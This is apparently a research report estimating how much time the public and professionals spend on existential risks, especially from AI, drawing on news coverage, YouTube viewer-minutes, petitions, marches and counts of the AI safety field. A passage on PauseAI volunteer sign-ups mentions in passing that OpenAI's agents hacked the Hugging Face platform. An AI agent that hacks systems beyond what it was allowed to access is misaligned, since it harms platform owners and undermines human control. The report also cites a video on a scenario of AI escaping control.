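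If AI made up 5% of all news, which is a guess, then about 0.14% of news articles would mention existential risk from AI. Someone who follows the news for 30 minutes a day would spend roughly 15 minutes a year on them. Coverage has very likely grown since October 2024, particularly after AI industry leaders warned of extinction in September 2026, but even a threefold increase would raise this person's total to only about 45 minutes a year.

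By contrast, Prolific North's *80,000 mentions and most are negative* describes a British study by the communications firm Mission Control. The firm counted 80,000 mentions of AI on UK broadcasts and concluded that national television and radio frame AI as "an existential risk or flashpoint". A mention may last only two seconds, so the count cannot be converted into minutes. A flashpoint could also be almost any controversy. The firm argues that broadcasters need more positive stories about AI, so it has some reason to describe the coverage as gloomy.

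All these figures describe what journalists published, which may differ from what people chose to read. Pew Research Center (2025) measured the audience more directly by recording a month of people's web browsing. One in ten people made a search related to AI, and 13% visited the website of an AI tool. Most of the searches were probably about products, work or homework, so the share who looked for information about AI catastrophe must have been well below one in ten.

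### Viewer-minutes

Online video is one of the few places where outsiders can measure time spent on AI risk specifically. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen, in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, set out to tell donors which YouTube channels about AI safety gave the best value for money. Marcus Abramovitch wrote a program that collected the number of views and the length of every video on a channel. He multiplied the two, and then multiplied the result by the share of a video that the average viewer watches:

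viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched

YouTube shows everyone a video's length and view count, but only the channel's owner can see the average percentage watched. Abramovitch used owners' figures when they sent them and otherwise assumed 33%, based on conversations with creators. At 33%, a 12-minute video with 100,000 views would count as 396,000 viewer-minutes, or 6,600 hours.

The donors' version of the formula also multiplies by three quality weights:

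- **Audience** compares the importance of the viewers with that of a random person, who scores 1. Most values should fall between 1 and 10, though an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
- **Fidelity** rates how well the video gets an important message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who explains AI safety.
- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1, according to how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear.

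The weights make sense for a donor who hopes to recruit researchers, but they don't belong in a count of time, because an hour is the same length whoever spends it. They are also very subjective. Abramovitch gave interviewer Michaël Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi used the same method and got 2.7, about 13 times as much.

Trazzi's more important objection was to the 33% default. He said that viewers watched about 40% of one of his good 12-minute videos, but an average of only 12% of his most viewed podcasts. A two-hour podcast with 50,000 views would have about two million viewer-minutes at 33%, but 720,000 at 12%. Using the default for long podcasts could therefore overstate their total viewing time almost threefold. The default seems about right for shorter videos. Abramovitch had first guessed 50% for the channel AI Species, but its creator said that 30–35%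 was more realistic.

Other errors in the data were larger. Trazzi said that the viewer-minutes listed for his TikTok clips were ten times too low. He also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to the institute's whole YouTube channel. The podcast had about one million views, and three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war had about 12 million. Abramovitch agreed that the institute's numbers were very uncertain. Viewer-minute totals based on estimates rather than creators' own records can evidently be several times too high or too low.

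Miles's channel is a good test of scale because nearly everyone Abramovitch asked to name an AI safety YouTuber mentioned Miles first. Using the 33% default, Abramovitch and Chen estimated that the channel had drawn 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or roughly 530,000 hours, over about ten years. If every viewer had been American, that would come to about seven seconds for each of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States over the decade, or 0.7 seconds a year. The actual American figure is lower because many viewers live elsewhere. The estimate leaves out Miles's appearances on other channels, such as Computerphile.

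For comparison, a 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl reached about 120 million Americans. That is 60 million viewer-minutes, nearly twice as many as Miles's channel drew in ten years.

If each of Miles's viewers had watched for half an hour in all, about a million people would account for the total. An estimate for the whole population therefore needs both the share of people reached and the minutes each of them spends.

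Podcasts about existential risk probably reach a limited audience too. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 54% of US adults had listened to a podcast in the previous 12 months, so no more than that share could have heard one on the subject in that time.

### Wikipedia, books and films

Fortune (2023) listed the most viewed English-language Wikipedia articles of that year, and none of the top fifteen was about a catastrophic risk as such. The closest were those on the film *Oppenheimer* (28.3 million views) and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer (25.7 million), who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. The article on Lionel Messi was fifteenth, with 16.6 million views, so any article on nuclear war or human extinction must have had fewer. Even 16.6 million one-minute visits, all by Americans, would add up to less than four seconds per American adult over the year.

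Most people also spend little time on Wikipedia, whatever the subject. Its English edition had 33.2 billion views from the United States in 2023, or about 124 per adult. At a minute each, that is about two hours a year across all subjects. Page views miss some readers, though. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, notes that language models also use the encyclopedia as a knowledge base, so people may learn what an article contains from a chatbot without opening the page.

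People can spend far more time on a book, but few people read any particular one. Suppose a serious book about existential risk sold 200,000 copies in the United States, and buyers read it for three hours on average, since many would never finish it. That would be 36 million minutes, or eight seconds per adult. Ten such bestsellers in one year would add less than a minute and a half per adult.

Films have much bigger audiences. Netflix counted about 360 million hours of viewing for *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satire about a comet heading for Earth, in its first 28 days. That is nearly 700 times the total for Miles's channel. If a third of those hours were American, they came to about 27 minutes per US adult.

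Only part of that time should count as time spent on existential risk. Many people watched *Don't Look Up* for its cast, and some may have missed that its makers meant the comet to represent climate change. Much of *Oppenheimer* concerns a dispute over the physicist's security clearance. A viewer of *The Last of Us*, a television series set after a fungal pandemic, may spend most of an episode wondering whether two characters will survive the night.

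But a film can make someone think about a real danger for the first time, so the middle estimate below counts a tenth of the time people spend watching stories about catastrophe. The tenth is a guess. Somebody could improve it by asking audiences leaving the cinema how much of the film they spent thinking about the real world.

### Minutes per adult per year

The estimate is the sum of the time spent on four kinds of engagement. The time for each kind is the share of adults reached multiplied by the minutes each of them spends on it per year. For news, those minutes are the time spent on all news multiplied by the share of news about these risks.

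| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| News: adults reached | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| News: minutes a day, all subjects | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| News: share of that time on these risks | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Videos, podcasts and books about the risks: adults reached | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Videos, podcasts and books: minutes a year each | 15 | 30 | 120 |
| Fiction about catastrophe: adults reached | 10% | 25% | 50% |
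| Fiction: minutes a year each | 120 | 120 | 300 |
| Fiction: share of that time counted | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Conversation and thought: adults reached | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Conversation and thought: minutes a year each | 20 | 60 | 365 |
| **Average minutes per adult per year** | **8** | **107** | **878** |

In the middle case, a person who follows the news spends 30 minutes a day on it, or 10,950 minutes a year, and 1% of that is about 110 minutes. Since 70% of adults follow the news, the average over all adults is 77 minutes. Videos, podcasts and books add 3 minutes, fiction adds 3, and conversation and thought add 24.

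The 1% estimate is a judgement based on the coverage figures. Climate change appeared in 1.3% of online news items in 2025, often in passing, and articles raising existential risk from AI may have been around 0.14% of news. Nuclear weapons and pandemics add an unknown amount. The low case counts only reports whose main point is the danger to humanity. The high case assumes that climate coverage has returned to its 2021 level and that AI and nuclear coverage have grown.

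Three minutes per adult per year on videos, podcasts and books adds up to 800 million minutes, about what 250 channels the size of Miles's would draw in a year. That total seems possible if it includes climate documentaries and large general-science channels, but a much higher one would be hard to believe.

The figures for conversation and thought have the least evidence behind them. In the middle case, 40% of adults spend a little over a minute a week on the subject, including any talk about climate change. That share is close to the 37% of Americans who told YouGov in 2025 that they had ever considered what they would do in a nuclear attack. In the high case, 60% of adults spend a minute a day. Time-use diaries can't show which case is right, since hardly anyone would report a one-minute thought to an interviewer.

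The estimate depends most on the share of news time devoted to these risks. With every other input at its middle value, raising that share from 0.3% to 3% raises the average from 53 minutes to 260. Going from the low to the high value for minutes of conversation and thought raises the average from 91 minutes to 229, and doing the same for daily minutes of news raises it from 56 to 183. A better count of YouTube views would hardly change the estimate. A researcher who wanted to narrow the range should start by recording which news stories a sample of people read and watched, and for how long.

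The low or high total would be right only if every guess were wrong in the same direction, so an average of one to four hours is much more likely than either extreme. Even the low case of eight minutes would add up to about 35 million hours across all adults, far more than the people who work on these risks spend on them.

In the middle estimate, each adult spends about 11 minutes a year on news about existential risk from AI, if that makes up 0.14% of news. If AI also accounts for a third of the other 30 minutes, the total for AI is about 20 minutes a year. Recent news coverage may have doubled that total.

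The 107 minutes a year is about 18 seconds a day, or one-thousandth of Americans' leisure time. The average American watches more than 107 minutes of television a day.

All these figures are means, and a small number of keen followers raise them. The median person probably spends less, perhaps between half an hour and an hour a year. That range is a guess too, because no published data show how unevenly the time is spread. Someone who avoids the news and whose friends never mention the subject could easily spend less than ten minutes a year on it.

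## How many people do anything about it?

Very few people do anything about existential risk that leaves a record. More figures are published on AI than on any other risk. Campaign groups report tens of thousands of signatures, low tens of thousands of people who have contacted politicians, and mostly hundreds of marchers, while the United States alone has about 267 million adults. Household preparation seems to be far more common. In 2020, about one in six Americans said they had a survival plan.

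### From watching to acting

Researchers know little about what people do after reading or watching something about these risks. 80,000 Hours has some relevant figures from AI in Context, a YouTube channel it launched in 2025. The channel's first long video describes *AI 2027*, a scenario for how AI might soon surpass humans and escape their control. By late December 2025, the video had 8.9 million views and had been watched for 1.4 million hours, more than two and a half times the ten-year total for Robert Miles's channel.

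For every 1,000 views, the video gained about 41 likes, 22 new subscribers and four comments. The team had no good data on whether anyone did anything outside YouTube. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but wasn't sure what to ask of them. One reader suggested that this should depend on the video's aim, such as starting discussions or getting people to contact their representatives. The team was also very unsure of the video's effects, and guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website.

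Campaigns that ask people to do something specific can count how many do it. ControlAI (2026), a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything), worked on 14 videos with creators who have over 20 million subscribers in total. Between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain used its online tools to contact their lawmakers, or about one person for every 670 subscribers. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many viewers act, because the creators' audiences overlap, many subscribers never saw the videos, and some people found the tools in other ways.

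People who have joined a mailing list are much more likely to act. ControlAI's list has over 200,000 people, a quarter of them in Britain, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails, or about one for every five people. Some of them probably wrote several times, in which case fewer than one in five have written.

### Signing a statement

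Signing a petition takes about a minute. The best-known recent one is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The statement's page lists 71,390 signatures in an undated count, and the total has probably grown since. The count includes 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, so anyone who signed both may be counted twice.

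Anyone in the world can sign the statement, and its 71,390 signatures amount to about one for every 80,000 of the world's nearly 6 billion adults. If every signature came from a different American, about one US adult in 3,700 would have signed.

Narrower petitions can attract about as many people. In June 2025, over 60,000 Americans urged the Senate to let states keep enforcing their AI safety laws, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). That is about one US adult in 4,500. State AI laws cover many harms besides extinction, so some of these people were probably thinking of other harms, such as chatbots' effects on children.

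YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them are promoting the statement on Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, which calls for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, the statement would collect more than 300,000.

### Writing to a politician

Campaign websites have made writing to a politician almost as quick as signing a petition. On ControlAI's *Mail your Congress Members* page, an American enters an address, and ControlAI generates a letter and mails it. According to the page, over 15,000 people have contacted their representatives, or about one US adult in 18,000.

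The 30,000 people who used ControlAI's tools up to January 2026 sent over 160,000 messages, about five each. They are roughly one in 11,000 adults in the two countries. ControlAI later counted over 195,000 messages. If people still sent about five each, roughly 37,000 people had written by then, or one adult in 9,000.

A headline about 195,000 messages could therefore make the campaign sound five times as large as it is. But ControlAI can count only the messages sent through its own tools, so these totals leave out anyone who writes to a senator without help, perhaps at much greater length.

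### Donating and joining

The number of people who give money is harder to estimate. Based on its own account of its resources, PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, has raised or spent about $600,000 since it began in 2023. If all of it had come in gifts of $25, there would have been 24,000 donations. The real number of donors is probably far smaller, because a few large gifts tend to make up most of the money in this field. For example, an anonymous funder from the AI industry backs the British group Pull The Plug.

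Vael Gates, a former full-time grassroots advocate, thinks that too few people are acting and that grassroots groups are very short of money compared with the rest of the AI safety field. The groups themselves wrote most of the descriptions that Gates (2026) collected in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, and they have an interest in that conclusion, but their small budgets are consistent with it.

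The size of PauseAI's membership depends on what counts as joining. The group's undated list of achievements includes over 2,000 members on its Discord chat server and over 100 volunteers. Elsewhere it describes a community of "thousands" of supporters and volunteers in more than 15 countries. If that meant 10,000 people, all American, they would be one in 27,000 US adults. Joining a chat server takes a click, and many members never post, so the number of volunteers is a better measure of serious effort.

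News can increase these numbers quickly. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of an October 2026 Guardian article, reports that volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They reached 681 during the week in September when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

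Coxon's post had over 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. PauseAI therefore gained about one volunteer for every 250,000 views. Most viewers had probably never heard of PauseAI, and many would have seen the post more than once, so this ratio is weak evidence of how many people the post moved. It does show that very little of the attention reached an organisation that was ready to use it. It is also unclear how many of the 681 went on to do any work.

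Local causes can attract a larger share of the population. The Guardian report also covers Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old countryside charity that opposes new data centres. Its supporter list grew from 400 to 4,000, or about one Scottish adult in 1,100. These supporters may worry about fields and the power grid rather than human survival, but the growth is some evidence that people join more readily when they can see what they object to.

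Current membership and donor counts for groups that work on nuclear weapons or pandemics are hard to find, so it is impossible to say whether AI groups are unusually small.

### Marching

Protests against AI have grown. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) describes a protest by about 20 people outside a government department in London in May 2024. A march in February 2026 past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind was the largest AI protest Britain had seen, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*.

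In March 2026, the interviewer Michaël Trazzi led a march in San Francisco that he called the biggest AI safety protest in US history. The whole crowd could have fitted into a couple of train carriages, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Financial Express (2026), Hindustan Times and the German site rf-news' *San Francisco* each gave a different turnout for a second march on 11 July. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) covers a third march, in September.

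London had two more marches late in the year, one by PauseAI UK and one by Pull The Plug. The counts come from Yeni Şafak, ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026). The shares in the table assume about 7 million adults in London and 700,000 in San Francisco.

| March in 2026 | Counts | Highest count as a share of the city's adults |
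|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February | Organisers: 500 over the day; Transformer: about 300 at the peak | 1 in 14,000 |
| San Francisco, March | Organiser: nearly 200; Transformer: between a few dozen and a couple of hundred | 1 in 3,500 |
| San Francisco, 11 July | Hindustan Times: over 200; rf-news: about 350; Financial Express: about 400 | 1 in 1,750 |
| San Francisco, 17 September | Africanews: dozens | Under 1 in 7,000 |
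| London, 21 November | Yeni Şafak: hundreds; ETV Bharat: roughly 1,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| London, 5 December | Mills: hundreds | Under 1 in 7,000 |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Both figures for February can be right, because people came and went, and the 500 includes people who attended an assembly afterwards. "Hundreds" could mean 900. The July figures are harder to reconcile, and the highest is about double the lowest.

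The shares are probably too high, since some marchers travelled from outside the city. Even 1,000 people would be only one in 55,000 British adults. The disarmament rally in New York in June 1982 drew several hundred times as many people.

The September march in San Francisco was small even though AI risk had just become front-page news. It took place on a Thursday, whereas the July march was on a Saturday, so people may have been willing to protest but unable to leave work.

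The marchers had different motives, so their number doesn't measure how many people worry about extinction. In February, the London crowd included picture-book illustrators who feared for their livelihoods, people who objected to data centres' water use, and a computing graduate who worried that AI might end humanity. In San Francisco in July, marchers complained about rents and job cuts as well as existential risk.

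Several people at the London march on 21 November told reporters they had come because of the risk of human extinction. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the invitation to the 5 December march there, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and damage to the environment, but doesn't mention extinction. Adding the two crowds together would give a fair total for protest against AI, but would overstate protest against existential risk.

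All this activity adds up to an estimated 19,000 hours, or fewer than 11 FTE. That total includes an assumed four hours on the day for everyone in the highest counts for the 2026 marches, taking "dozens" as 50 and "hundreds" as 500. It also includes an assumed two minutes for each of ControlAI's 195,000 messages and one minute for each signature on the two petitions. The middle estimate of Americans' total engagement, about 476 million hours a year, is roughly 25,000 times as large.

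A few committed people can spend more time on these risks than a crowd does. If PauseAI's 100 volunteers each gave four hours a week, they would spend about 20,000 hours a year, more than all the marchers, letter-writers and signatories combined.

### Preparing the household

Preparing for a disaster appears to be thousands of times as common as going on a march, though it can cost more if it means buying food, water filters or a shelter. YouGov (2020) surveyed 1,225 US adults on 27–28 February 2020, and 17% said they had an apocalypse survival plan for their family. The same share today would be about 45 million adults.

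This number needs more caution than the others because it comes from a poll. A "plan" could be a stocked basement or an agreement to meet at a grandmother's house. The poll took place as COVID-19 was arriving in the United States, when more people than usual may have been thinking about disaster. Among those with a plan, 22% thought a global pandemic was the most likely cause of an apocalypse, and 18% thought climate change was.

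A survival plan may help a family through a global catastrophe that leaves survivors, but it does nothing to prevent one, which is the aim of a letter or a march. Only 42% of all the adults surveyed thought they would survive a week or more.

### What the counts miss

**Voting** could involve more people than all other actions combined. Well over 100 million Americans voted in each of the 2018 and 2022 midterm elections. If AI as an issue changed how 1% of a similar electorate voted, that would be over a million people.

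In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin judged AI perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against the Republicans in the November 2026 midterms. A month earlier, the pollster David Shor had ranked AI 22nd out of 39 issues by importance to voters, about level with crime, in figures quoted in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. An issue can swing some votes without being important to most voters, but the gap is wide enough to make Wiblin's judgement doubtful. Many of the votes that AI did swing may have been about jobs or electricity bills rather than catastrophic risk.

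Local referendums have the same problem. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that about 45 data centre measures were on American ballots in November, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. The main complaints were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

**Private conversation** leaves no record either. The first suggestion in 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* for people who can't change jobs is to tell friends, family and colleagues frankly about their concerns, which many apparently don't do. A worried doctor who persuades a dozen relatives over a year may do more than someone who signs three petitions, but only the petitions would appear in the totals.

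Few people **change jobs** because of these risks, and those who do give up a lot. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Joseph Miller suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI's British branch. Someone who works full-time on the problem for a year puts in as many hours as 450 people who each spend four hours at a march.

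## How many people work on these risks, and how do their hours compare with the public's?

The most complete count of the AI safety field found the equivalent of about 1,100 people working full-time in September 2025, and the number today may be a few thousand. Together, the roughly 267 million American adults probably spend more hours on the dangers of AI than those 1,100 workers do, perhaps 45 times as many. But each full-time worker spends over 5,000 times as long on the subject as the average adult. Counts for nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids are much less reliable and depend heavily on which jobs are included.

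### Counting the AI safety field

The 2025 count gave about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), an earlier count by the same author, gave about 300 and 100 for the same two groups.

The newer count lists 70 technical organisations and 45 others. Its author found them using Google and an AI research tool, then checked each organisation's staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and who had written its research before making an intuitive guess at how many FTEs worked on AI safety there. The UK's AI Security Institute was the largest, with 50 technical FTEs and 25 in governance. The European AI Office also had 50 and Anthropic had 40. OpenAI had 15 technical researchers and 10 people in governance, and many organisations had five or fewer.

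People who knew some of these organisations disputed the figures.

| Organisation | FTEs listed | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 technical | About 18, according to a member of staff |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 | Perhaps a quarter of that, according to a member of staff |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical | Over 40, according to one reader |
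| Apart Research | 10 and 40 | Appears twice by mistake |

These errors nearly cancel out. Correcting all four would lower the total by about 11, or by 41 if the larger Apart Research figure is wrong. The omission of people from the list probably affects the total more than these errors do.

The list would not include a university researcher who spends half the week on making AI models safer and half on ordinary benchmarks, or someone who works only on safety in a department that never uses the phrase "AI safety". A staff member from the Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that the list shows how many people work at AI safety organisations, and the author agreed. The list also had no Chinese research groups.

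Another reader used revisions to the figures for past years to estimate how many people the latest count missed. The 2022 count put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, while the 2025 count put it at more than 100. The reader reasoned that if each new count finds people whom earlier counts missed, the true number is probably 50% to 100% higher than the latest count. That would put the technical total between 900 and 1,200.

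This argument is weaker than it looks, because the author also changed the method. The 2025 count assumes that every organisation has always had as many staff as it has now, so it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it opened. This also makes the field's growth look too slow. The author's fitted curve shows technical staff growing by 21% a year, but a rise from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year. In about 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 20 people worked full-time on this kind of technical research.

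Part of the rise from 100 to 500 in policy and advocacy comes from looser counting. A comment on the 2022 count proposed five FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre, because many of its 21 research fellows worked elsewhere, while the 2025 list gives it 25. Still, the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 between the two counts, so much of the growth must be real.

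80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* describes 1,100 as a likely undercount, because the list covers only organisations that call their work AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI, but does not show how it reached that figure.

To show how few people focus on the gravest risks from AI, 80,000 Hours notes that one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The exact number is uncertain, and a footnote in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives 4,459 from one source and 3,000 from another. The comparison also counts the charity's entire staff, most of whom presumably don't work on preventing the collapse of civilisation. A fairer comparison would count only environmental staff who work on extreme climate change, and that number might be small too.

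Nobody seems to have published a newer full count. If technical staff kept growing at 21% a year and other staff at about 30%, the author's fitted rate for them, the 1,100 would have grown to roughly 1,450 by December 2026. If the whole field kept growing as fast as it appeared to between 2022 and 2025, the total would be nearer 1,700.

### Trainees and applicants

Many more people are trying to join the field. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and probably several hundred more will finish policy fellowships. These are training programmes in which newcomers usually do research under a mentor. If the average technical fellow works full-time for three months, which is a guess, 2,250 fellows would add about 560 FTEs for the year, equal to about half of the whole 2025 count.

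It is less clear how many of them stay. MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If 80% of all 2026 fellows did the same, the field would gain about 1,800 people in a year, more than the whole 2025 list. Either the field is already much larger than 1,100, or many fellows attend more than one programme, or many won't find jobs in the field, and probably all three are true to some extent. Experienced researchers who can supervise beginners are scarce, so organisations tend to hire people who need little supervision.

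Unsuccessful applicants also spend time on the subject, and people may well spend more time applying to work on AI risk than protesting about it. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If the average across all fellowships is 5% and an application takes three hours, 2,250 places would draw 45,000 applications, which would take 135,000 hours. That is about seven times the 19,000 hours that marchers, signatories and letter-writers spent in the campaigns counted earlier.

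The 2025 list also includes 20 FTEs at PauseAI and 10 at ControlAI, who together would work 54,000 hours a year. So the staff of these two campaign groups probably work nearly three times as many hours as the marchers, signatories and letter-writers combined.

### Nuclear weapons, pandemics and asteroids

No similar list exists for the other risks, and even 80,000 Hours compared causes by funding because staff numbers were harder to find. Its funding table from about 2017 allows a very rough estimate of staff. The table lists $10 million a year for AI safety research, and the same article mentions about 20 full-time researchers, or $500,000 per researcher. That seems high, perhaps because the $10 million also paid for people other than those 20. The table below therefore also shows the result at $200,000 per person.

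| Area | Yearly spending, about 2017 | FTEs at $500,000 each | FTEs at $200,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | $1–10 billion | 2,000–20,000 | 5,000–50,000 |
| Extreme pandemic prevention | $1 billion | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| AI safety research | $10 million | 20 | 50 |

These figures are old and predate the changes COVID-19 made to pandemic spending. The method also assumes that all the money pays for people, but much of it probably buys equipment, such as radiation detectors or laboratory supplies, so the true staff numbers could be well below those in the table. The table mainly shows that nuclear security was a large field when AI safety research employed very few people.

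**Nuclear weapons.** Governments presumably provide most of the money for reducing nuclear risk, and charities seem to pay for far fewer people. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, estimated that quadrupling philanthropic funding for this work in perpetuity would cost $6 billion. An endowment of that size paying out 3% a year would add $180 million a year. Quadrupling a budget adds three times the existing amount, so existing donations would be about $60 million a year, enough for 120 to 300 people at $200,000 to $500,000 each. Donors may therefore pay for fewer people to work on nuclear risk than on AI risk.

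Longview also estimated that a tenfold increase in funding for projects to make advanced AI safe and beneficial would cost $1.5 billion. That implies existing funding of roughly $150 million to $170 million a year, at least 15 times the 2017 figure.

The World Health Organization employs over 8,000 people, but most of them presumably work on existing diseases and health systems rather than on the worst pandemics.

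**Asteroids** also lack usable staff figures, though governments seem relatively well organised. A December 2025 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, as summarised by the World Academy of Art and Science, found coordinated international responses to asteroid threats but nothing comparable for tipping points in the Earth's climate and ecosystems. The foundation considers tipping points the higher risk, so organised effort evidently doesn't match the size of the danger.

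The number of people working on **climate change** depends heavily on which jobs are counted. About 16.2 million people worldwide worked in renewable energy in 2023, thousands of times as many as work on AI safety. Installing solar panels helps to limit warming, though an installer may have taken the job because it was nearby and paid well. If only people who study or try to prevent a civilisation-ending climate catastrophe count, there may be a few hundred, though nobody seems to have counted them.

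### Researchers who study catastrophe in general

Some academics study existential and global catastrophic risks as a subject in its own right. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents that mentioned "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". The number published each year grew from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

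The search returned unrelated papers, such as medical ones that use "existential risk" for the effect of an illness on a patient. To remove these, the researchers grouped documents that cited the same works, then read titles and abstracts to decide which groups were relevant. After this and other filters, 1,105 documents remained. AI was the largest specific topic, with climate change a close second.

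The number of papers gives only a rough estimate of the number of people working on these risks, because one paper may take a month and another five years. If each took one person a year of full-time work, 150 papers a year would mean 150 FTEs. The true number could easily be half or double that, and some of these people are also included in the count for the AI safety field.

Two findings suggest that the group is small. In some areas, such as research on feeding people after a catastrophe, a few authors wrote most of the documents. The total number of papers also dipped in 2020, though it did not dip in science as a whole. Papers on pandemics increased that year while the number on other topics fell or stayed flat, and Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had switched to COVID-19. In a larger field, other people would probably have kept working on the other topics.

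The search badly undercounts older subjects. Nuclear war did not form a group of its own, even though scholars have studied it for decades. Many of these scholars probably write about deterrence, arms control or nuclear winter without using either term. Jehn and colleagues stress that the literature relevant to these risks is much larger than the literature that uses the terms.

### Dung beetles and ice cream

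Arguments that the world neglects existential risk often use two comparisons. Both were reasonable when first made, but they measure less than people tend to assume.

Bostrom published the better-known comparison in 2013, using an August 2012 search of Scopus, a database of academic papers. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, the search found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Bostrom's chart also had bars for Star Trek and zinc oxalate.

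The search counted papers that matched a phrase. It probably found most of the relevant papers on dung beetles, since nearly everyone uses that name, but a paper on nuclear winter, asteroid impacts or smallpox could bear directly on human survival without containing the words "human extinction". Bostrom acknowledged in a note that a great deal of academic work dealt with individual risks. The chart does show that very few academics were writing about extinction as such, which was worth pointing out.

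Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* objected to a version of the comparison that included snowboarding, arguing that someone will devote a career to any topic. That may explain the dung beetle papers, but not why so few people had devoted their careers to studying human extinction.

The figure of fewer than 50 is now out of date. Jehn and colleagues found more than three times that many documents for 2023 alone, though the two counts aren't directly comparable because their search used different phrases and a different database, and covered the full text of some documents. Research on dung beetles has presumably grown too, so only a new search of Scopus could show whether there are still more papers on dung beetles.

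80,000 Hours reproduces the chart and captions it with the claim that existential risk research gets less funding than dung beetle research. But the chart counts papers, and the cost of a paper can range from almost nothing for a philosopher to millions of dollars for a laboratory. The claim about funding is very unlikely to be true today. *Democratising Risk* reports that philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions focused on existential risk.

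At a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, Ord said that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream. The world ice-cream market was worth about $60 billion in 2018. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts spending on targeted efforts to reduce existential risk at less than 0.001% of gross world product, which was then roughly $85 trillion. That is less than $850 million, so the ice-cream market was at least 70 times as large.

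The comparison with ice cream depends on counting only "targeted" spending. Someone who counted everything that makes a catastrophe less likely would conclude that the world spends far more on safety than on ice cream. 80,000 Hours' table had over $300 billion a year going to climate change, or five times the ice-cream market. Its upper figure for nuclear security, $10 billion, is more than ten times Ord's total.

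Spending on targeted work is still far below spending on ice cream. Even if 5,000 people now worked on severe risks from AI at $500,000 each per year, they would cost $2.5 billion a year, about a twenty-fourth of the 2018 ice-cream market. At that cost per person, the field would need about 120,000 people to match that market.

Ord also compared the $1.4 million yearly budget of the international body that supports the ban on biological weapons with the $2.8 million it cost to run an average McDonald's restaurant. The body is a small secretariat that helps governments carry out the treaty. Its budget shows how little they were willing to pay for that job, but it leaves out whatever they spend on biosecurity at home.

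### The public's hours against the professionals'

At 1,800 hours each, 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers work 1.98 million hours a year. The 267 million adults in the United States would match that if each spent 27 seconds a year.

The middle estimate is that the public actually spends 107 minutes a year per adult on all existential and global catastrophic risks, including about 20 minutes on AI. Only those 20 minutes should be compared with the hours worked in the AI safety field, since the rest mostly concerns other risks. Across all adults, the time spent on AI adds up to 89 million hours a year, or 45 times the field's total.

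The table repeats the calculation with larger workforces and with the low and high estimates of the public's time. Assuming AI takes the same share of the total in each case, the average adult spends 1.5 minutes on AI risk in the low case and 164 minutes in the high one. Each cell shows how many hours American adults spend on AI risk for every hour worked in the field.

| Size of the AI safety field | Low: 1.5 minutes per adult | Middle: 20 minutes | High: 164 minutes |
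|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 FTEs | 3.4 | 45 | 370 |
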